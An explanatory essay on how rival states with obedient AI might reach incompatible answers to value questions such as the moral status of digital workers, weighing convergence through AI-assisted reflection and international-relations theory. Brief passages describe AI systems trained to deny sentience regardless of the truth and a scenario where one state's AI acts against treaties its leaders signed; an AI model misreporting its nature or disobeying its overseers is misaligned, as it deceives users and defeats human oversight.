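# When Rival States with Advanced AI Settle Value Questions Incompatibly

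## How could states with obedient AI reach conflicting answers to moral questions?

Advanced artificial intelligence raises moral questions that engineers cannot answer on everyone's behalf, such as whether a computer system can be wronged, or how far a government may use AI to shape what its citizens believe. Much AI safety research instead studies how to make an AI system do what the people running it want. Even if that research succeeds, whoever gives the AI its orders will still have to answer the moral questions. Often that will be the governments of powerful states, which have never agreed about morals and have no higher court to settle their disagreements. Two such governments, each with AI that obeys it, could reach answers that cannot both be carried out, and how they would respond is a question for international relations as much as for ethics.

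### What an obedient AI leaves undecided

The technical name for this kind of obedience is intent alignment. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined an AI system as aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. Christiano compares such a system to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what their employer wants. The assistant may mistakenly buy apples for an employer who prefers oranges and still count as aligned, because the definition concerns motives, not knowledge or skill.

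Christiano's definition of alignment deliberately excludes moral knowledge. He separated getting an AI to try to do the right thing from "the problem of figuring out which thing is right", which he considered less urgent and likely to need quite different methods. Critics think the field has neglected this second problem ever since. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) complains that alignment researchers hardly address whose values they are aligning systems to.

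An intent-aligned system need not be a mute tool. On Christiano's account it also helps its operator work out what the operator wants, to the extent that the operator would welcome the help. So a government that asks for searching moral advice can have it, and a government that wants none will hear none. (Whether good advice would bring rival governments closer together is a separate matter.)

Operators of obedient AI still have to answer value questions, which are questions about what is good or right that facts alone do not settle. One example is how to treat a digital mind, a computer system that may have experiences or interests that matter morally. Suppose two governments read the same research and both estimate a one in ten chance that a certain system suffers. One bans the system and the other licenses it. They agree on every fact but disagree about how much risk of cruelty a given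 gain can justify.

### How a government settles a value question

A state fits the role of operator awkwardly because its ministries, courts and voters want different things, and private companies build most of its AI. In practice, "what the state wants" is a value settlement, meaning a working answer to a value question that is built into the state's laws, institutions and AI systems. A state may have such a settlement without anyone having thought it through.

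American state legislatures offer a good example. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts twelve states where legislators have introduced bills since 2022 to declare AI systems non-conscious, to deny them legal personhood (legal rights and duties, which corporations also have), or to do something related. It lists four states where such bills have passed: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient". The Oklahoma House passed its bill by 94 votes to 2, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), even though the AI company Anthropic describes the moral status of its own model as "deeply uncertain".

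The bills' backers have real reasons, including religious belief, child safety and a wish to keep humans accountable for harm. An Idaho legislator quoted in *Legal Personhood of Potential People* did not want children "to be inferior to artificial intelligences". But many of the bills share nearly identical text, and they have met almost no organised opposition and drawn little expert input. This suggests that a legislature can settle one of the hardest questions in the philosophy of mind by copying another state's bill.

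Argentina's government, by contrast, has sent Congress a bill to create the "non-human corporation", which AI agents could run, signing contracts and holding assets, with human shareholders optional. *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), from Argentina's Office of the President, defends this as a framework the future will need anyway. The plan is more limited than it sounds, since a human must still answer for the company's debts, as The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) points out. The bill had not become law by late September, when ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) reported experts' warnings against it. It contradicts Idaho's law on legal standing but does not address whether AI can suffer, since a corporation can own property without anyone supposing that it feels pain.

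Governments also settle value questions when they buy things. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued in December, requires US federal agencies to write two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", into their contracts for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Agencies must make these terms material to payment, so that they can drop a vendor who refuses to fix a violation. The Department of Energy (2026) has since passed the principles on to its own purchasing staff. The memorandum does not bind private buyers, only encourages the same approach for national security systems, and lapses after two years unless the budget director extends it. Even neutrality requires someone to decide which judgments count as dogma and which as history. The memorandum also suggests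 that agencies ask vendors about any changes they made to comply with a foreign government's rules, apparently because a product could carry another state's answers to value questions.

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* of 2023 require providers to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", but only in services they offer to the mainland public. A later draft of rules on human-like AI also called for training datasets in line with "socialist core values and traditional Chinese culture", according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*. The government published the final rules in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The law firm Latham & Watkins says they target emotional dependency and psychological harm among users of AI companions.

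Conflicting answers could also come from the advice governments ask AI for, which is harder to see from outside. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes two commercial pressures on developers. Customers want companions that act as if they have feelings, while owners of AI labour prefer systems that deny being sentient or say they enjoy serving, "whatever the truth of the matter". A minister who asks such a system whether it can suffer will get the answer its developer trained it to give, and may take that as evidence.

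In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI research podcast AXRP, Christiano raised the related worry that once a society has settled on what it wants, there is no outsider to notice a mistake. People who went down a bad path are, by definition, happy with where they ended up.

Conflicting answers matter more if they are locked in, meaning that the values or institutions behind them become extremely hard to change. The Regulatory Review objects that the American personhood laws settle the question permanently, but a later legislature can repeal a statute, so these laws are at most a mild case of lock-in. MacAskill and Moorhouse have a stronger form in mind. Even a dictator today depends on supporters who can desert, but a regime with loyal AI could store a snapshot of a model it trusts and keep replacing its automated officials and soldiers with fresh copies. Obedience makes this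 possible because the AI replaces people who might have refused an order.

### Four questions on which states could differ

The status of digital minds is the nearest of the four questions, and experts disagree so much that almost any government can find respectable support for its answer. They disagree partly over whether the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness or whether consciousness requires biology. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that the architecture of current neural networks makes them unlikely to be conscious, and that even a conscious one would lack the kind of consciousness that grounds personhood. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, address the fear that rights would stop people from shutting down a dangerous system. They think US law could recognise an AI as a person and still permit a reversible suspension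 that preserves its stored state.

Even if states agreed that some AI systems matter morally, they would face further questions. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what death means for a being that can branch into copies, and who should vote. A rule of "one AI instance, one vote" would give power to whichever AIs copied themselves fastest.

States could also disagree about redesigning human beings. Advances in neuroscience or brain–computer interfaces might let people choose their own preferences, or their children's. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a believer who alters their own mind so that no argument can shake their faith, never undoes the change, and then does the same to their children. One government might protect this as religious freedom, another might call it child abuse, and a third might adopt it as policy.

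Space resources are so vast that a small lead in claiming them could matter a great deal. Earth intercepts less than one-billionth of the Sun's output. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that whoever first builds industry off the planet could far outgrow everyone else without attacking anyone, and that settled star systems may be easy to defend, which would make the first division of them close to final. Whether the first arrival deserves to keep what it finds and what the resources should be used for are both value questions.

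The last question is how far AI may shape citizens' beliefs. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, cut people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted a couple of months. Many people would welcome that, but they might feel differently if a ministry chose which beliefs needed correcting. Governments already disagree about how far they should make such choices.

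### When a difference becomes a conflict

Most moral differences between states can coexist. One country permits something, its neighbour forbids it, and each lives by its own rule. Two states' answers are incompatible only if no possible future would satisfy both, so that satisfying one state means denying the other what it wants.

A running example of two invented states shows how easily states with obedient AI can reach conflicting answers to a moral question. State P forbids digital workers that may be able to suffer, while State Q builds its economy on them. Both have AI that does what they ask. P and Q do not stand for the United States and China, or any other pair of countries.

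If P's rule is "no such workers in P", many futures satisfy both governments. If it is "no such workers anywhere", none does, because satisfying P would require dismantling Q's economy. The two cases can differ only in the reach of the rule, with the same facts, technology and views about suffering in both. P has a motive for the wider rule, since anyone who thinks Q's workers may be in agony will think it just as bad abroad as at home. Q sees a foreign power demanding that it give up its livelihood to protect software.

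Scarcity can also make two states' goals incompatible, even when neither cares how the other lives. If both governments want the whole of the same asteroid, their goals conflict whatever their philosophies.

A slower route is economic competition. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that countries that protect digital beings by law could fall behind countries that don't, and might lower their standards to keep up. They think industrial output could eventually double every few years, or even every few months. Suppose Q's economy doubles every two years and P's, without the forbidden workers, every four. If they start out equal, Q's economy is four times the size of P's after eight years. P's purely domestic rule might then fail even though Q never opposed it. This growth forecast depends on the forbidden workers being much more productive than whatever P can lawfully use instead.

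### Why the question is live, and what could follow

As of December 2026, the United States and China lead the field of AI, and American officials and executives speak openly of a race between the two. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They also observe that AI coding agents now play a crucial part in building AI, and they see this as the possible early stages of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own improvement. If progress does speed up, governments may have to answer within a few years moral questions they would otherwise have argued over for generations.

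P and Q could deal with each other in four broad ways. They could coexist, with P disapproving of Q but leaving it alone. They could compete ideologically, as the Americans and Soviets did, each trying to win over third countries and perhaps the other's citizens. They could go to war. Or they could bargain. For example, Q might agree to use only workers that both sides think are incapable of suffering, in return for something it values more. A real relationship would probably mix several of these and change over time.

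All four assume that intent alignment works, so that P's systems try to do what P wants and Q's what Q wants. This assumption is meant to isolate one problem, not to predict what will happen. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that researchers have no widely agreed method for aligning advanced AI. If alignment fails everywhere, the quarrel between P and Q may hardly matter. In Christiano's stock example, the AI wants paperclips and humanity wants to flourish, and the future becomes a compromise between them on terms that may be very poor for humanity. The two governments would then have a common interest unrelated to digital workers.

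If only one side's AI disobeyed, the situation would be messier. Q's leaders might sign a treaty in good faith while their systems did something else, and P would struggle to tell whether Q's leaders had broken their promise or their AI had malfunctioned. Rendall and colleagues warn that states racing each other will skimp on safety, so a dispute over values that feeds a race also makes it less likely that either side's AI will obey.

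## Would AI-assisted reflection bring rival answers together?

State P and State Q both have AI that can help them think about whether digital workers suffer and what to do about it. If careful thinking tends to lead people to the same conclusions, the quarrel may be temporary, because good advice and enough time would change the mind of one or both governments. Many people find this plausible, but Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue against it in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They report that a surprising number of their early readers thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what is truly valuable and then pursuing it.

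### The case for convergence

Much moral disagreement is disagreement about facts. Two people may argue over legalising euthanasia only because they expect different effects on society. Others disagree because one of them has made a reasoning error they would admit if someone pointed it out. AI should be good at fixing both problems. If P bans the workers because it thinks they are in pain, and Q uses them because it thinks they feel nothing, a better science of consciousness could end the dispute without changing anyone's values.

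AI might also be better than people at moral philosophy itself. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect it eventually will be, and expect it to raise considerations no human has thought of. They quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs.

Wealth could help too. People's selfish wants tend to run out sooner than their wish to do good, so a very rich Q might decide it can afford to be kind to its workers. The very rich show little sign of this today. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of what their fortunes would earn at a 5 per cent return.

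The World Values Survey, which has collected data on religion, family, personal freedom and similar topics in dozens of countries since 1981, seemed to show societies following a common path. As they industrialised and then moved into knowledge-based work, their people generally became more secular and put more weight on self-expression. Most non-democracies also now pretend to be democracies, which would have seemed bizarre two hundred years ago.

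### Why more reflection might not help

Moorhouse and MacAskill think people today agree less deeply about values than they seem to. Almost everyone values health, wealth and autonomy, but largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of getting what you want can both support curing a disease. With vastly more power, they would disagree. The first might aim for a state of undifferentiated bliss in which people hardly want anything, which the second would regard as a disaster. P and Q can likewise agree on growth and medicine while both are scarce, but once AI supplies plenty of each, they have to decide what ends these should serve.

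Some agreement also comes from pressure. Polygamy was a defining practice of the Mormon Church until the US government pressured it to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Countries gave up the slave trade under British pressure, and Germany and Japan embraced democracy after losing World War II. If much of the moral convergence of the past two centuries happened this way, it is little evidence about whether two states would converge when neither can coerce the other.

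Better advice may not change this, because leaders choose their advisers. Politicians today pick people who broadly share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, but rarely ask whether it is wrong. An obedient AI makes it easier to keep advice within that outlook, since Q can tell its system to take the present economy as given and reason from there. Even a leader who wants the truth may not be able to follow the argument. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this difficulty by imagining explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

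People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres are still close together whichever way they went, but after a hundred miles, a slight difference in direction will have put them far apart. Moorhouse and MacAskill picture reflection as at least partly a random walk. In a purely random walk, taking a hundred times as many steps leaves two walkers about ten times as far apart on average. But if good arguments pull them even weakly towards a common view, the typical distance between them eventually stops growing. Whether reflection brings rival answers together therefore depends a lot on whether ethics contains anything for people to discover by reflecting.

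Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that convergence is unlikely whether or not moral realism is true, meaning that some moral claims are correct whatever anyone thinks of them. If it is true, there is a correct answer for reflection to find, but that answer would probably strike most people as weird, even alien, and far from what they already want. Philosophers disagree about whether believing that something is wrong necessarily gives a person some motive to avoid it. If it does, people who suspect that the truth will demand sacrifices have a reason not to look for it, much as many of us avoid lectures about giving to charity. If it doesn't, they can accept the truth without changing what they do. Q's ministers might refuse to commission a study of worker suffering, or they might read it, accept its findings and still renew the licences.

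Now suppose realism is false and what is good depends on what people prefer. On the simplest version, "better" means "what I prefer", and since P and Q prefer different things, they have nothing to converge on. On a more sophisticated version, what is good, for each person, is what they would prefer after ideal reflection. Everyone's ideal reflection might end in the same place if there were one correct way to reflect, but anyone who doubts objective moral truths has little reason to believe in an objectively correct method. And if people choose their own methods, they will differ over how far to trust their first intuitions and how far to follow an argument. Even two people who became classical utilitarians, and so wanted as much happiness as possible, would have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently.

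This second half of the argument shows only that nothing would force people to agree, not that they won't. They might agree anyway, because humans have a lot in common. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that shared human preferences are much too weak to produce agreement, and that relying on them is like expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. That seems right for finding the single best future, but less so for deciding whether to run workers that are in agony, where there are only a few possible answers and ordinary sympathy might be enough to choose between them.

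### What has happened to national values

The World Values Survey allows a rough test of whether modern life brings values together, because forty of its questions about values appear in all seven waves. The answers come from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Countries moved further apart on 27 of the forty questions. The spread between them grew by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 61 per cent on euthanasia. Between each country's first and most recent surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 per cent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 per cent in Pakistan.

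This fits with the older finding of a common path, because countries can move in the same direction at different speeds. Canada and Hong Kong both roughly doubled their income per head between 2000 and 2020, to about $50,000, and people in both places became more accepting of homosexuality. Acceptance rose more in Canada, so the gap between them grew by half. Neighbouring countries became more alike, and the widest gap opened between rich Western countries and the rest of the world.

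The trend has slowed. Among 33 countries with data from each of three decades, the gap in values grew between the 1990s and the 2000s but did not clearly change in the 2010s. The survey also records what people think after living ordinary lives, which is very different from reflecting for years with a brilliant adviser. So these data count against the idea that wealth and contact are enough to bring values together, but they are much weaker evidence about whether AI-assisted reflection would.

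### What happens when people deliberate with AI

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator on 5,734 people in the UK. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought people would reach agreement if they deliberated rationally under ideal conditions. In groups of about five, each person privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements, and a second predicted how each person would rank them. The system used these predicted rankings to simulate an election and showed the group the winning statement. The participants criticised it, and the system wrote a revised version.

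Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of trained amateur mediators 56 per cent of the time. They also changed their minds a little. Tessler and colleagues scored each group by the gap between the share of members on one side of a question and the share on the other, so a four-to-one split scores 60 and unanimity scores 100. Scores rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. When other participants read one another's opinions without a mediator, the score did not change.

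The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and there was some evidence that participants' views moved in the same direction on four of the other eight questions. Nobody changed their view on Brexit. A dispute over the basis of Q's economy would probably be more like the Brexit question than the prison one.

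An AI that only asks questions has a more modest effect. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to spend seven minutes talking to a neutral chatbot about their views, writing down their thoughts alone, or watching an irrelevant video, before discussing a policy in groups of three. During the discussion, the gap between a group's most extreme members shrank by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale after the chatbot, 0.45 after solitary writing and 0.37 after the video. But over the whole session, people who had talked to the chatbot changed their minds no more than the others, though more of their change came before the discussion began. Solitary writers went into the discussion with slightly more extreme views than people who had watched the video.

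A Finnish trial offers some evidence on how much the AI matters compared with the talking. It randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, meet by video with a human moderator, or use a Stanford platform where software runs the discussion. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026, *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*).

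Talking doesn't reliably produce agreement either. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, analysed two large forums held on the Stanford platform. In 2022, 6,342 people from 32 countries discussed the governance of virtual worlds, and disagreement grew on 28 of 71 questions. It grew on only two among people who answered the same survey twice without deliberating. In a 2023 forum on generative AI, disagreement grew on four of 44 questions. Participants in both forums did reconsider their views, but they didn't all move in the same direction. On nearly every question, they changed places relative to one another more than the comparison group did.

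In a third event, held with American colleges, Goyal and colleagues found that groups tended to move towards whichever position their members voiced most, and that even people who stayed silent on a topic moved with them. They can't show that the discussion caused the movement. If it did, P and Q are less likely to converge by reflecting separately, because P's citizens would mostly be listening to each other. Earlier research by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein found that like-minded people become more extreme when they deliberate together.

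The closest thing to a test across a real conflict is a case study with no control group. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, worked with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza. An AI system drafted joint statements from the views that had support on every side, and each final statement won at least 84 per cent agreement on each side. That level of agreement is remarkable during a war, but the participants already worked for peace. Their five demands to world leaders include a ceasefire and the release of all hostages, but leave out where any border should run.

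Group experiments like these can show that strangers who disagree will often accept a common statement and that a fair process sometimes shifts their opinions, but not that governments would do the same. Nobody in the British groups had to give up an industry. A negotiator for Q who found P's case convincing would still have to persuade a cabinet and the companies that own the workers. P and Q would also have to agree on a mediator, and each would distrust an AI that the other had built. Even an honest mediator could serve one side better, since *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* points out that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in languages other than English. However, the Habermas Machine ran on Chinchilla, a small and dated model, and a modern mediator might do considerably better.

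### How much agreement would peace need?

Much less than Moorhouse and MacAskill were looking for. They asked whether people would agree closely enough to bring about a nearly ideal future, and if only a narrow range of futures qualifies, even small disagreements can spoil it. P and Q could disagree about the ideal future for ever without fighting. (Moorhouse and MacAskill are themselves more hopeful about partial agreement combined with moral trade, in which each side gives way on what matters less to it.)

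A shared test for suffering might be enough to settle the dispute. Suppose scientists in both countries come to agree that most of Q's workers almost certainly feel nothing, but that a few designs might. Q could drop those few without losing much, and P could tolerate the rest, even though the two governments still disagree about how much suffering a given gain would justify. This compromise depends on the suspect designs being few and easy to give up. If the science showed that Q's most productive workers are all in pain, P and Q would agree on the facts, but P would have a stronger reason to interfere.

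They could also agree on what they will not do to each other. Before bringing the sides together, Konya and colleagues separately asked Israeli Jews and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza which lines they would not cross and which they could not accept the other side crossing. For each of the three lines that mattered most to one side, the other had already named a related line it would not cross. For example, the Palestinian participants would not accept calls for forced displacement, and the Israeli participants had ruled out talk of deporting Palestinians. Similarly, P might rule out sabotaging Q's data centres and Q might rule out exporting its workers to P, without either changing its mind about whether the workers matter.

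The smallest change that would make the rival answers compatible is for P to keep its ban but stop insisting that it apply everywhere. None of these experiments measured whether reflection makes people more or less willing to limit a moral rule to their own country.

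## Which answers can a state keep inside its own borders?

If P limits its ban to its own territory, the quarrel ends only if what Q does with its workers affects Q alone, or if P can tolerate the effects outside Q. One country's answer to a moral question can affect foreigners through physical danger, resources that nobody owns, people and software that cross the border, and foreigners' concern for the victims.

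### How a domestic rule reaches outsiders

In 1986 fallout from the Chernobyl nuclear plant drifted across much of Europe, though other governments had no say in how the Soviets ran the plant. Q's AI workers might pose a similar danger if they could break into P's power grid, or if Q let them design viruses in unsafe laboratories. P would have good reason to complain even if it thought the workers felt nothing. But Q could address a safety complaint by improving security and allowing foreign inspections, without giving up any workers. Q would also have its own reasons to take the complaint seriously, since an accident would probably hurt it first.

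Shared resources cause a different kind of trouble. The most useful orbits have limited room for satellites, and debris from one country's satellite can destroy another's. If its workers let Q build rockets much faster, Q could fill the best orbits while P was still obeying its own ban. P would object to Q's share of the orbits, and would object just as much if Q had used ordinary machines. The two governments could divide the orbits, but Q would have little reason to accept half while it was growing faster.

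P's citizens could travel to Q to do what P forbids, as patients already travel for operations that are illegal at home. More importantly, P's companies could send work to Q over the internet and get the results back without any worker entering P. P could ban or tax such purchases, much as Britain once set higher duties on slave-grown sugar to protect sugar grown by free workers, which was more expensive. Kaufmann and Pape estimate in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) that this protection cost British consumers at least £5 million a year from 1835 to 1846, after which Parliament equalised the duties.

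P could offer asylum to digital workers under the rule Britain applied to slaves after a court case in 1772, that any who reached its soil became free. A slave who escaped to Britain left the owner with one slave fewer, but a digital worker that sends a copy of itself to P leaves the original still working in Q. Q loses nothing, and P has to look after a refugee that may be able to copy itself again.

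A state can object morally to what happens inside another state without being affected by it. If Q sealed its borders, launched nothing into space and ran its workers on perfectly safe machines, P could still object to how those workers were treated. P's objection would be a meddlesome preference, meaning a preference about what happens inside someone else's domain. Such a preference can be justified, as when someone wants the neighbours to stop beating their children.

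Governments will find it hard to tell these complaints apart. French and American observers suspected that Britain was using its patrols against slave ships to gain control of the seas. Q may likewise suspect that P's talk of suffering is an excuse to cripple Q's faster-growing economy. P may be tempted to present a moral objection as a safety concern, because other countries are more likely to listen to one.

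### Sen's paradox for two states

In a world with meddlesome preferences, two simple principles can conflict. The first is that each state decides what happens at home. The second, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the worse one is never chosen. The economist Amartya Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that no rule for making collective choices can respect both principles for every possible set of preferences.

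Sen's example involves two men and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel that several countries banned as obscene. In Econlib's retelling, Mr Prude wants nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let Mr Lewd read it. Mr Lewd would most like Mr Prude to read it, and his second choice is to read it himself.

Now suppose there is one batch of digital workers, which P, Q or nobody will run. P wants nobody to run them but thinks it would treat them more gently than Q would. Q wants the work done and would rather P did it, because P would bear the costs and could no longer credibly criticize others for cruelty.

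| | P's ranking | Q's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Neither runs them | P runs them |
| Middle | P runs them | Q runs them |
| Worst | Q runs them | Neither runs them |

"Q runs them" and "neither" differ only in what happens inside Q, so home rule lets Q choose between them, and Q chooses to run them. "Neither" and "P runs them" differ only in what happens inside P, and P chooses neither. So home rule puts "Q runs them" above "neither", and "neither" above "P runs them". But both governments prefer "P runs them" to "Q runs them", so the Pareto principle puts "P runs them" back on top. The ranking goes round in a circle:

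P runs them > Q runs them > neither > P runs them

Every outcome is worse than some other outcome under one of the two principles. If both states use their rights, P abstains and Q runs the workers, but both states would rather P ran them.

The circle depends on P preferring to run the workers itself rather than leave them to Q. P would have no such preference if it cared only about its own territory, or if it hated using the workers itself even more than it hated Q using them. This last attitude may be common. *The Moral Geography of British Anti-Slavery Responsibilities* (2012) finds that a sense of national complicity was crucial in getting Britons to sign petitions or give up slave-grown produce. People who feel that way are unlikely to take over a cruel industry in order to run it more kindly. Sen's exact paradox may therefore be rare between states, but P would still face the more ordinary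 problem that home rule leads to an outcome it finds appalling.

Allan Gibbard replied to Sen in 1974 that people can give up their rights when using them would backfire. *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* (Karni, 1976) describes this as a new version of the liberal principle that no longer conflicts with the Pareto principle. In Gibbard's system, P should anticipate that if it insists on "neither" rather than "P runs them", Q will use its own right and run the workers, which P likes least. P therefore does better to waive its right to abstain. Q keeps its right, because using it doesn't leave Q with anything worse than "neither". Once P waives its right, the circle breaks and "P runs them" wins. In effect, the two states sign a contract under which P runs the workers and Q doesn't.

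It is a rather uncomfortable solution, since the state that thinks the workers may be suffering ends up running them. It is also fragile. Once Q has shut down its own programme, P would like to stop too, and if P stops, Q would like to start again. Each would need some way to check what the other was doing at home, which is exactly where home rule was supposed to keep foreigners out. (Other trades might suit both sides better.)

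If P is right about the workers, the contract also decides what happens to beings who never agreed to it. Prude and Lewd don't face this difficulty, because a book cannot suffer and they can bargain over it without wronging it.

Letting each side describe the situation in its own terms, with P saying "torture" where Q says "running software", would not help either. Sen's paradox assumes that everyone uses the same descriptions, but Mapping Ignorance reports a proof by the philosopher Hun Chung that individual rights can still conflict with the Pareto principle when people understand the same events differently.

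### When may one state override another's answer?

P might decide that Q has no right to settle this question. The classic discussion is John Stuart Mill's *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859). Mill thought that starting a war for an idea was as criminal as starting one for territory or revenue, because nobody may force their ideas on other people. He also thought that foreign armies should generally not help a people overthrow its own rulers, because people who don't want freedom enough to fight for it will soon lose it, and because fighting for it teaches people the habits they need to keep it.

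Mill allowed some exceptions. A country may intervene in self-defence, to help a people held down by a foreign power, or to restore the balance when another foreign army has already joined in. He also approved of using influence abroad to end a "national crime and scandal to humanity", such as the slave trade. This last exception supports only persuasion, so it would let P campaign against Q's workers but not invade.

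Mill made one much more dangerous exception to the rule, for "barbarians." He thought they had no rights as a nation except to treatment that would prepare them to become one, and he used this to defend British rule in India, including the annexation of the kingdom of Oudh. A government that thinks its neighbour is torturing millions of minds might easily conclude that the neighbour is barbarous too. If that were enough to suspend the rule, the rule would protect only countries whose morals the accusing government already approved of.

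Michael Walzer's *The Moral Standing of States* (1980) reaches a similar position without the contempt. Walzer argues that foreigners know too little about another country's history and loyalties to judge whether its government represents its people, so they should presume some "fit" between the two and stay out unless the lack of it is "radically apparent". Citizens may rightly rebel against a government that foreigners have no right to attack. His argument is about military intervention, and he doesn't rule out all diplomatic or economic pressure.

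To show that his objection isn't only to bloodshed, Walzer imagines that Sweden has a chemical that would turn everyone in a repressive Algeria into a Swedish-style social democrat. Nobody would be hurt, and nobody would even feel a sense of loss. Walzer prefers Swedish politics and is still certain that the Swedes should not use it, because Algerians value their own religion and politics. (Whether AI could do something like this is the subject of the next section.)

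Even so, the presumption fails when a government massacres or enslaves its own people or, Walzer adds, expels very large numbers of them. Heads of state and government agreed to something similar in 2005. Their text, given in the United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect*, makes each state responsible for protecting its "populations" from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. If a state manifestly fails to do so and peaceful means are inadequate, the others say they are prepared to act together through the Security Council, case by case. P could not use this to justify acting alone. And if Q were a permanent member of the Council, or had an ally that was, it could count on a veto.

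McMahan warns in *Intervention and Collective Self-Determination* that even a state with a just cause, acting partly from moral motives, is almost certain to exploit its advantage in ways that harm the country it enters.

### Would the exceptions cover digital workers?

The case for including Q's workers is strongest under Walzer's exception for slavery. He says he means the word in its dictionary sense, and that slaves take no part in a people's self-determination. If Q's workers are persons whom companies own, copy and delete, then Q's elections and traditions are no evidence of whether those workers accept their condition. P would then have no reason to defer to a political community that treats them as equipment.

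A massacre of human beings is usually plain enough once outsiders learn of it, but experts who know everything about Q's workers could still disagree about whether they feel anything. Suppose the workers are all alike, so that either all of them suffer or none do. If P puts the chance that they suffer at one in ten, and Q runs a billion of them, the expected number of victims is a hundred million, which looks like an overwhelming reason to act. But there is also a nine in ten chance that there are no victims, and a war would certainly kill people. Someone who goes by the expected number may favour war, while someone who follows Walzer will say that nothing is radically apparent and stay out. This seems to me the hardest part of the problem, and neither Mill nor Walzer had to face it.

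If Q's digital workers never complained, that would not show that Q was treating them well. Walzer assumes that murder, slavery and mass expulsion are always condemned, at least by their victims. But Forethought points out that designers could make digital minds that never complain about servitude and even genuinely enjoy it, though it might still be bad. Such workers could never pass Mill's test of being willing to face danger for their freedom. P also could not treat their contentment as a reason to ignore their servitude, because Q's engineers designed them to be content.

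P would also need some idea of what a rescue would involve. Freed slaves can go on to live their own lives, but bombing Q's data centres might destroy the minds P wanted to save. Even if P captured the machines intact, it would have to choose between running a billion workers itself, keeping them switched off, and redesigning them to want something else.

### What Britain paid to end the slave trade

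Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade shows how far a state will sometimes go over a practice abroad. In the years before Parliament banned the trade in 1807, British ships carried 52 per cent of the slaves who crossed the Atlantic, and British colonies grew 55 per cent of the world's sugar. For the next sixty years, Britain bribed, pressed and sometimes forced other countries to end their own trade. Kaufmann and Pape call this the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate that about 5,000 British people died in the campaign and that it cost Britain an average of 1.78 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. By comparison, Norway, the most generous donor of development aid between 1975 and 1996, gave 1 per cent.

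Very little of that cost came from interfering with foreigners. The navy, diplomats and courts cost only 0.05 per cent of national income. Britain lost far more by giving up its own slave trade (0.55 per cent) and by exporting less to the British West Indies (0.54 per cent). Rivals who kept importing slaves took over the market, and Britain's share of world sugar production fell to 15 per cent by 1850. Likewise, P's own ban might cost it much more than any campaign against Q, and Q would gain some of what P lost.

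The campaign also led to war scares with the United States in 1841 and Spain in 1853, and to a short war against Brazil in 1850. A dispute over searching French ships helped spoil relations with France, and Britain reluctantly sought an alliance with Russia, its main strategic rival.

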